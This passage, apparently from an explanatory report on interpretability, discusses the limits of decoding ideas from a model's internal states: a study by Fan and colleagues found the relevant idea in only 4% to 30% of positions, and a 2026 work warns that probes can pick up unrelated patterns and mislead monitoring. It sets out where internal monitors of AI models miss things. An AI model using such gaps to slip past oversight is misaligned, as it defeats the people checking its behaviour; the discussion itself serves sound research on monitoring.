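This was the clearest of a few chosen examples, and the method has large gaps. In the cases Fan and colleagues examined, only 4% to 30% of the positions in a recording contained the relevant idea. In a larger set of English recordings, more than a third of the leading words were Chinese. A filter that checked random positions for English words would therefore miss a lot. The researchers tested only one family of models, and they note that the words might have been in the recording despite the failed transcript.

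A probe can also pick up a pattern unrelated to what the model is doing. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that poor tools of this kind can lead people to monitor the wrong features. It argues for testing each claim about what a pattern means by changing the internal states and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Such tests require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.
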